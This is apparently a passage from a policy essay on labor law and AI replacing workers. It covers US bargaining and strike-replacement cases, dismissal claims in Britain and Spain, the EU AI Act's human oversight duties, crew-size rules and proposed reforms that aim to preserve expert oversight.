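His proposal changes less than it might seem to, because under *Fleetwood* the employer must already prove its justification. It would mainly make the timing count against the employer from the start, giving employers a reason to produce the dated budgets and supplier contracts that outsiders seldom see.

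The hardest case for the proposal is an employer who says the strike itself proved its workers too expensive. Gantt would make that employer show exactly how the strike raised its costs and why automation makes more sense now than before.

Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year, a machine that does the same job costs $54,000, and a strike costs the employer $9,000 per job. The employer can't recover the cost of the last strike, so only future strikes matter. If it expects one every three years, the worker effectively costs $53,000 a year and is still cheaper than the machine. If it expects one every two years, the worker costs $54,500 and the machine is cheaper. The employer's case therefore depends on a guess about how often its workers will use their right to strike.

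An employer could meet Gantt's requirement with a careful spreadsheet and still be automating because its workers might strike again. The NLRB's wording in *Fleetwood* seems stricter, because a wish to avoid strikes is a reason related to labor relations. If the strike instead won a raise to $55,000, the machine would be cheaper even if nobody struck again. The employer would then have a better business reason to automate, but might have to bargain over the decision.

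The proposal is hard to reconcile with *Mackay*. An employer may permanently give a striker's job to another person without showing that this saves money, so it seems odd to presume bad intent when the employer gives the job to a machine. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Great Dane Trailers* (1967) that if an employer has a legitimate justification and its conduct does only slight harm to workers' rights, the conduct is unlawful only if an anti-union motive is proved. Permanently automating every striker's job does more than slight harm, but so does permanently replacing every striker with a person, which *Mackay* allows.

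The best reply is that employers have more need to make replacements permanent when the replacements are people than when they are software. A replacement worker may refuse to cross a picket line for a job that lasts three weeks, but an employer can rent an AI system for the length of the strike and then cancel it. This reply is weaker for custom machinery, which an employer is unlikely to buy for a few weeks' use.

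The presumption would also encourage employers to sign the contract for a new system the week before a strike, which might speed up automation. It would not have helped the eating-disorder helpline's staff or TikTok's moderators in London, because neither group had gone on strike.

### When an employer must bargain

An employer that isn't hostile to a union can still break the law by failing to bargain with it. US law requires bargaining over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", and two Supreme Court cases show how this might apply to automation.

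In *Fibreboard* (1964), a manufacturer told its maintenance workers' union, four days before their contract expired, that it was giving their work to a contractor. It expected to save about $225,000 a year. The NLRB accepted that the motive was economic, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first. The Court reasoned that the contractor's staff would do the same work in the same plant, that the company was making no capital investment, and that it wanted to reduce labor costs, which unions and employers routinely negotiate. The Court upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay.

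Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately that the ruling did not require employers to bargain over decisions such as investing in "labor-saving machinery". He considered such decisions central to an owner's control over a business.

The second case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company was losing money on its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home and wanted its weekly fee raised from $250 to $500. When the home wouldn't agree, the company ended the contract and gave its 35 or so workers there three days' notice, about four months after they had voted for a union. The Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision. An employer must bargain over a decision that eliminates jobs only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business, and here a union could have done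 little about the fee dispute.

The company did have to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, and do so early enough for the talks to matter. The Court said in a footnote that it was expressing no view on automation.

AI rented by the month is more like the contractor in *Fibreboard* than the machinery Stewart described. If an insurer keeps handling the same claims in the same office, invests little, and wants to cut its wage bill, a union could offer savings that might change the decision to use AI. The union's case for bargaining is weaker if AI comes with a redesign of the whole business. The NEDA helpline might have fallen under *First National Maintenance*, because the charity said it was giving up a service for reasons such as legal risk, which bargaining with its staff could not have resolved.

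Even when the employer must bargain, it can usually go ahead once the talks reach a genuine deadlock. Bargaining over the effects of the change may be the most useful for safety, because a union can ask for a longer handover or for experienced staff to supervise the new system.

### The charge against Microsoft

On July 6, 2026, Microsoft announced 4,800 job cuts, about 2.1% of its workforce, according to Fortune (2026). They included 1,600 jobs at its Xbox video game business, which planned to cut another 1,600 over the following year. CWA, the game workers' union, said in *Union Video Game Workers Fight for Rights Amidst Xbox Layoffs* that the first round included hundreds of unionized workers. On July 15, CWA filed a charge with the NLRB accusing Microsoft of refusing to bargain.

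Aftermath's *Unions File Unfair Labor Complaints Against Microsoft* lists the allegations in the charge as breaking or changing a contract, withholding information, bargaining in bad faith, and coercion. AI was not at issue. The union says Microsoft had to negotiate over the layoffs before making them, because many of the workers were still bargaining for a contract and an employer may not change their conditions on its own during bargaining. Microsoft could answer that closing or shrinking parts of a business is the kind of decision that *First National Maintenance* leaves to employers.

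The memo announcing the cuts, which Insider Gaming published in *Asha Sharma's Full Memo On Xbox Layoffs*, doesn't mention AI either. In it, the Xbox chief executive blamed low profit margins, too many studios and as many as 14 layers of management. CWA demanded talks on severance, contracts with outside vendors, transfers to open jobs, and the right to be recalled. Microsoft may have had other, undisclosed reasons, but on this evidence the layoffs shouldn't be counted as a case of AI replacing workers.

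The case does bear on the loss of experience. A CWA official complained that the company was losing institutional knowledge, according to Engadget's *Microsoft accused of unfair labor practices*. By late July the two sides were bargaining over the effects of the layoffs. CWA District 2-13's *CWA/ZeniMax QA Effects Bargaining Update* (2026) says the union wanted members back in full-time jobs, while Microsoft would consider only a short-term arrangement. The update also asked members to look out for contractors advertising jobs like theirs. If this account is right, Microsoft still needed some of the work done, and the union was more worried about other people doing it than about software doing it.

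A ruling could take a long time. Aftermath reports that the NLRB had a historic backlog after going nearly a year without enough members to decide cases.

### What claimants must prove in the United States, Britain and Spain

Most of the AI disputes described earlier involved dismissals without a strike. All three countries prohibit dismissing people for union activity, but they divide the burden of proof differently.

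| Claim | What the workers' side must show | What the employer must show |
|---|---|---|
| US: refusal to take back economic strikers | They struck, offered to return and did not get their jobs back | A legitimate and substantial business reason |
| US: dismissal for organizing | Union activity was part of the reason | It would have dismissed them anyway |
| US: failure to bargain | The employer had a duty to bargain over the matter and did not; motive is irrelevant | If it disputes this, that the matter was outside the duty or that it had bargained to a deadlock |
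| Britain: dismissal for union reasons | Some evidence of a union reason; employees too new to bring an ordinary claim must prove it was the main reason | What its main reason was |
| Spain: dismissal in reprisal | Facts that point to a reprisal | Objective, reasonable and proportionate grounds unrelated to one |

In the United States, workers also need the NLRB's general counsel to take up their case, because they can't bring one to the board themselves. British and Spanish workers can go to a tribunal or court directly.

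Britain's Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason was union membership, union activity or support for union recognition. The tribunal then doesn't ask whether the employer acted reasonably. The Act also prohibits "detriment", which means treating someone worse for one of these reasons without dismissing them. The TikTok moderators in London relied on both rules and asked for reinstatement and lost pay, according to Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*.

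Their case could depend on whether union activity was the main reason for the dismissals. If the tribunal finds that TikTok was cutting moderators anyway and that the union vote only brought the date forward, the dismissal claim may fail. The quality analysts have a simpler argument, because choosing people for redundancy on union grounds is unfair even when the redundancy is genuine. They can point to colleagues outside the union who kept similar jobs.

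A separate British rule on inducements bars an employer from making offers to members of a union that has or is seeking recognition if the employer's main purpose is to stop collective bargaining from setting their terms of employment. A company that offered moderators a bonus for agreeing to negotiate their pay individually could break this rule. Announcing redundancies would not, because it offers workers nothing in return for giving up collective bargaining.

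Spanish courts can declare a dismissal void if it violates a fundamental right, such as the right to strike, to join a union or to go to court. The employer must then take the worker back and pay the lost wages. If a dismissal is merely unfair, the employer can usually choose to pay compensation instead.

A minority union, FIST, asked a court in September 2026 to apply this rule to the Barcelona moderators who had worked on Meta's content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). More than half of them had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, which could suggest that the layoffs were a reprisal. But their employer, Telus, dismissed the others too, after Meta ended the contract, and the main unions had agreed to the layoff terms. To counter this, FIST argued that Meta and Telus operated as one group, which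 Meta denied. The court gave no date for its decision.

### Lawful but unsafe, unlawful but safe

Under these laws, legality depends on why an employer replaced its workers and whether it followed the right procedure, not on how well the replacement works. A chemical company that decides to automate its control room two years before a strike, bargains over the decision and pays generous severance has probably acted lawfully, even if the new system misses leaks that its old operators would have caught. Another company would break the law by installing a system purely to punish its operators for joining a union, even if that system caught twice as many leaks and made people living near the plant safer.

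Safety evidence can still help a court judge an employer's motive. An employer that dismissed its staff without first testing the software will find it harder to argue that efficiency was the real reason. TikTok's internal remark that some content needed human judgment could help the moderators prove motive, but it is not evidence of how many harmful videos users later saw.

Reinstating workers can also bring back people who know an operation's hazards, but the order may come too late to help much. The maintenance workers in *Fibreboard* lost their jobs in July 1959, and the Supreme Court did not rule in their favor until 1964. The plant's maintenance had changed little by then, and the company could end its maintenance contract on 60 days' notice. But workers returning to a plant that had used a new AI system for five years might find that much of what they knew no longer applied.

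## Human oversight rules: what they demand and whether they protect expertise

Human oversight rules cover who supervises an AI system after it replaces workers, whereas labor law mostly concerns why the employer replaced them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, has the most detailed oversight rules. It requires competent overseers for some AI systems, but an employer could comply with most of its oversight rules after dismissing everyone who used to do the work.

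### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The Act's oversight duties apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits, ranking emergency calls, or keeping gas and electricity supplies safe. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

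Content moderation is not on the list, so these duties would not cover the AI that took over work from TikTok's moderators in Berlin. The duties would probably not cover a European chatbot like Tessa either, unless it sorted emergency patients by urgency or counted as a medical device.

According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, when the EU writes separate detailed rules for AI in trains and cars, it must take account of the part of the Act that covers the design of AI systems, but need not take account of the part that requires competent overseers.

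None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems used for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The amendment, which the National Law Review reports came into force on July 27, postponed both dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2, 2028 for products.

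Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A private company that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, which gives employers and vendors a reason to deploy before the deadline. The exemption may not last long, because vendors often update their systems. For example, the change that let Tessa write its own replies would probably have counted as significant.

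One duty about staff knowledge already applies to all AI systems, but the amendment weakened it. Employers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff working with AI knew enough about it. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is about design and applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

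- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

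The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and, if it seems dangerous, suspend the system and alert the authorities.

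Article 26 does not specify how much competence is necessary. It sets no minimum experience, no test and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. It also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider specified.

Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives that the workers "will be subject to the use of" the system. This wording better fits people whom software schedules or evaluates than people it replaces. The duty sets no minimum notice period and gives no right to bargain, so it is weaker than the 60-day clause in Politico's contract, but the Act lets countries and union agreements give workers more protection.

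*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the problem, but the deployer controls how many cases they handle and how tired they get. An overseer who understands automation bias can still accept wrong suggestions because there is no time to check them.

### A worked case

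Suppose it is 2028 and a private company answers a region's ambulance calls during the day under a public contract. After a pay dispute, it dismisses its twelve experienced dispatchers and installs a new AI system that ranks calls by urgency and sends ambulances. It hires one reviewer, who has never worked in dispatch and has taken the vendor's two-week course. The system handles 600 calls in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every 48 seconds.

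| Duty | What happens | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider: let overseers understand, override and stop the system | The vendor supplies a manual, an override key and a stop button | Yes |
| Provider: enable awareness of automation bias | The course includes a lesson on it | Probably |
| Deployer: follow the instructions | They ask for a trained operator but give no number | Yes |
| Deployer: competence | The reviewer passed the vendor's test but has no experience of emergencies | Open to dispute |
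| Deployer: training | The reviewer completed the course | Probably |
| Deployer: authority | The reviewer may override any ranking or stop the system | Yes |
| Deployer: support | There is nobody to consult and less than a minute per call | Doubtful |
| Deployer: monitor, report and suspend | The reviewer would report any fault they recognized | Formally |
| Deployer: keep logs | The system stores them automatically | Yes |
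| Deployer: inform workers | The company sends the union and the reviewer a letter a week beforehand | Probably |
| Deployer: assess the effect on fundamental rights | A report describes the oversight arrangements, including the single reviewer | Yes |

The last duty comes from Article 27, which applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, among others. These organizations must send their results to a regulator but don't need its approval before starting.

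A strict regulator could still object to the arrangement. Under Article 14, oversight includes noticing anomalies, and someone who can't tell that the system has ranked a heart attack too low arguably lacks "the necessary competence". The caseload is also hard to reconcile with the requirement for "necessary support". The company would reply that the reviewer passed the vendor's test and that the law leaves staffing to the employer. The duties don't apply yet, so neither side has a ruling to rely on.

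None of these duties requires the company to compare its new oversight with the old. A regulator could find the reviewer competent without learning that twelve better-qualified people had left. If the company had instead kept the dispatchers as overseers for a year and then dismissed them, it would have had to update its rights assessment but not show that the change was safe.

### Rules that fix a number or a qualification

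Nuclear plants operate under a stricter rule. For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required at least four licensed operators, two of them senior operators, on each shift at a site with one running reactor. Their licenses cover only that plant. To keep a license active, an operator must normally work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter.

The required number of operators prevents one person from having to do everything, the license tests knowledge of the particular plant, and the quarterly shifts address the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. Under these requirements, a plant that dismissed its operators could not replace them with one newly trained reviewer. But such a rule is expensive, and it suits a few sites where an accident could be catastrophic better than it suits thousands of offices using AI.

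US railroads have a weaker rule. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), from the Federal Railroad Administration, the national rail regulator, requires at least two crew members on a train, except in one-person operations that do not pose significant safety risks. The railroads sued, but on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the rule two to one, so it remains in force.

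The Federal Railroad Administration's two-person train crew rule still has powerful opponents. In September 2025 a Republican congressman introduced a bill to repeal it, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that the largest railroads asked the Trump administration to scrap it, calling it "an unsubstantiated mandate." But the administration defended the rule in court, and the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, publicly thanked it.

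Opponents of the two-person crew rule have a fair point about the evidence. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have run safely and that no substantial data show a second person is necessary. According to WDEZ, the rule followed a union campaign to keep crew levels and came when the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, had drawn attention to rail safety. The derailed train had three people on board, so the accident is poor evidence for requiring two.

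The rule's exception is easier to defend than the crew size it requires. Before the rule, a railroad could cut a crew to one person without a rigorous risk assessment or even telling the regulator, according to METRO Magazine. Now it has to make a case for doing so. PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) reports that First Coast Railroad has asked to run trains with one person, and that the regulator invited public comments until May 14, 2026. The possibility of special approval also helped the rule survive in court. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, it was one reason the judges gave less weight to the railroads' predicted labor costs.

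Requiring a minimum number of people does little to ensure that they have the right skills. In May 2026, while its crew rule was before the court, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind a 2024 rule on certifying railroad signal employees. If it rescinds that rule, railroads will still need two people on most trains but will no longer have to certify signal employees under it.

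### Assessing staff cuts before making them

Some hazardous industries must assess a reorganization before carrying it out. Under Licence Condition 36, British nuclear sites must assess changes to their organizational structure or resources and may have to justify the safety of those changes to the regulator, according to Human Factors 101. At chemical plants, HSE relies more on guidance, including a method published in 2001 for checking staffing before and after a change. HSE inspectors have also served companies with formal notices over reorganizations, and some of these notices ordered an activity to stop.

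Accidents led to much of this attention. In 1992, a fire at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in England killed five people while workers were heating a vessel of unstable sludge to clean it. HSE found that a recent reorganization had contributed indirectly by leaving staff inexperienced and overworked. At BP's Texas City refinery, where 15 people died in 2005, managers had assessed a series of organizational changes only informally. These accidents had several causes, so an assessment might not have prevented them.

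This approach would help most in the ambulance case, because the company would have to compare the twelve dispatchers with the single reviewer. It also allows cuts that don't affect safety. Its weakness is that the company usually assesses its own plan, and Esso skipped a required assessment before the Longford explosion.

### Review that loosens in stages

A rule could also allow less oversight as a system builds a track record. For example, a state could let an AI system prescribe acne creams on condition that a physician approved every prescription for the first 100 patients and, for the next 400, reviewed decisions after they were made. From then on, a physician would check only a weekly sample.

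The number of patients in each stage limits what the physicians can learn. If the system makes a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, there is about a 10% chance of at least one such mistake in the first 100 patients and about a 40% chance in the first 500. The review could therefore move to weekly samples before anyone has seen the problem. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, but ambulance dispatch would need far more cases in each stage.

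Staged review has a practical advantage over sudden replacement because experienced staff judge the system before their role shrinks. An employer that dismisses its staff first can't get that judgment unless it hires equally experienced reviewers from elsewhere.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He examined 41 policies that prescribe it and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge of checking them, and vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm.

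In the ambulance case, the reviewer would be easy to blame. If a caller died after the system ranked the call too low, the company could say that the reviewer had the authority to override the ranking and failed to use it. The company's decision to give one beginner 600 calls a day might get less attention.

The objection also matters in the United States, where human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

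A weak check can still be better than none. Even the inexperienced radiologists described earlier chose the right category for about a fifth of the mammograms the AI got wrong. A person with a stop button can also halt a system that has obviously broken down.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. Suppose an agency's staff make 30 errors in 1,000 cases, a new AI system makes 50, and a reviewer would catch 10 of those. If the agency would adopt the system anyway, the reviewer reduces errors from 50 to 40. But if the agency would have rejected the system without a reviewer, the promise of review leads it to adopt the system, and errors rise from 30 to 40. Green's argument is strongest for systems that officials would be embarrassed to use unsupervised and weakest for systems already better than people.

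Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their planned form of oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. This would improve on the AI Act, which accepts a reviewer without proof that they catch errors. The proposal would be harder to apply to private companies, which don't usually need public approval for the software they use.

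### Five possible reforms

Five changes could make oversight rules protect expertise more directly. To compare their costs, suppose an employer wants to keep only two of its ten experienced reviewers, who each cost $50,000 a year.

A rule could require employers to carry out a safety assessment before cutting oversight staff. If an employer planned to go from ten reviewers to two and the assessment took six weeks, keeping the other eight for that time would cost about $46,000, plus the assessor's fee. Employers would object to the delay, especially those in financial trouble. A union could also prolong it by disputing every finding, which would keep reviewers employed even if they caught few errors. The best protection against this is to set a deadline and use planted errors to compare the ten reviewers with the two who would remain.

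The law would also have to define oversight staff. In Quinn's *Campaigners Demand TikTok “Comes Clean” Over AI Job Cuts*, TikTok's head of public policy for northern Europe says about a third of the 400 London jobs at risk were in a team that did work such as labeling data. Those workers may never have removed a video, but losing them could affect the moderation software's accuracy if their labels helped train or test it. A definition limited to people who approve decisions would exclude them.

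A minimum number of experienced reviewers would be harder to evade but more expensive. Requiring five instead of two would cost another $150,000 a year. New companies would object that nobody has experience with a service that has just started, and vendors would object that the rule reduces the savings from their product. The minimum would also preserve jobs without improving safety if the five approved whatever the system suggested, or if the system became so accurate that their corrections did more harm than good. As on the railroads, an employer should be able to go below the minimum by proving that fewer reviewers would be safe. The employer would also have to train beginners, or it would eventually run out of qualified reviewers.

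Parallel running means keeping the old team at work while the new system handles the same cases, and comparing their decisions without acting on the system's. Three months would cost $100,000 for the eight reviewers, plus the software. Employers would dislike paying twice, and workers might resent helping to test their replacement. After a bitter dispute, workers would have a reason to exaggerate the system's faults, so an outsider should judge the disagreements. The trial might never end if everyone had to agree that the system was ready. Fixing the required error rate in advance would avoid that, but three months would still be too short to catch rare faults, since one that occurs every eight years would have only about a 3% chance of appearing.

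Protected reporting channels cost less. They require a place to report faults outside the employee's own management, someone to investigate, and a ban on punishing the person who reports. Managers may fear that employees will file reports to make themselves harder to dismiss. This could happen if the law protected anyone who filed a report from every layoff, since it would then preserve jobs whether or not the reports were useful. Protecting them only from retaliation would limit the problem, though a tribunal would still have to decide why someone lost their job. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a reviewer may want to report a danger that breaks no rule. Reporting channels also don't help if the people who could recognize the danger have left.

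Finally, rules could require employers to publish error data. Rechecking 200 random cases a week, at five minutes each, would take an expert about 17 hours a week and cost roughly $21,000 a year. Companies would object that the figures invite lawsuits and help people evade their systems. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Quinn also reports that TikTok told MPs that automation removed 86% of the harmful content the company took down. That figure is no substitute for error data because it leaves out the harmful content TikTok missed.

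Error data could show that the software does better without union members, so unions may like the data less than they expect. If employers published only the software's errors, the figures could also protect jobs for no good reason. A 3% error rate would alarm people who didn't know that the workers the software replaced got 5% of cases wrong. Employers should therefore publish both rates and count dangerous errors separately. With those figures, a regulator could tell when to end a period of parallel running and when a minimum number of reviewers no longer makes anyone safer.
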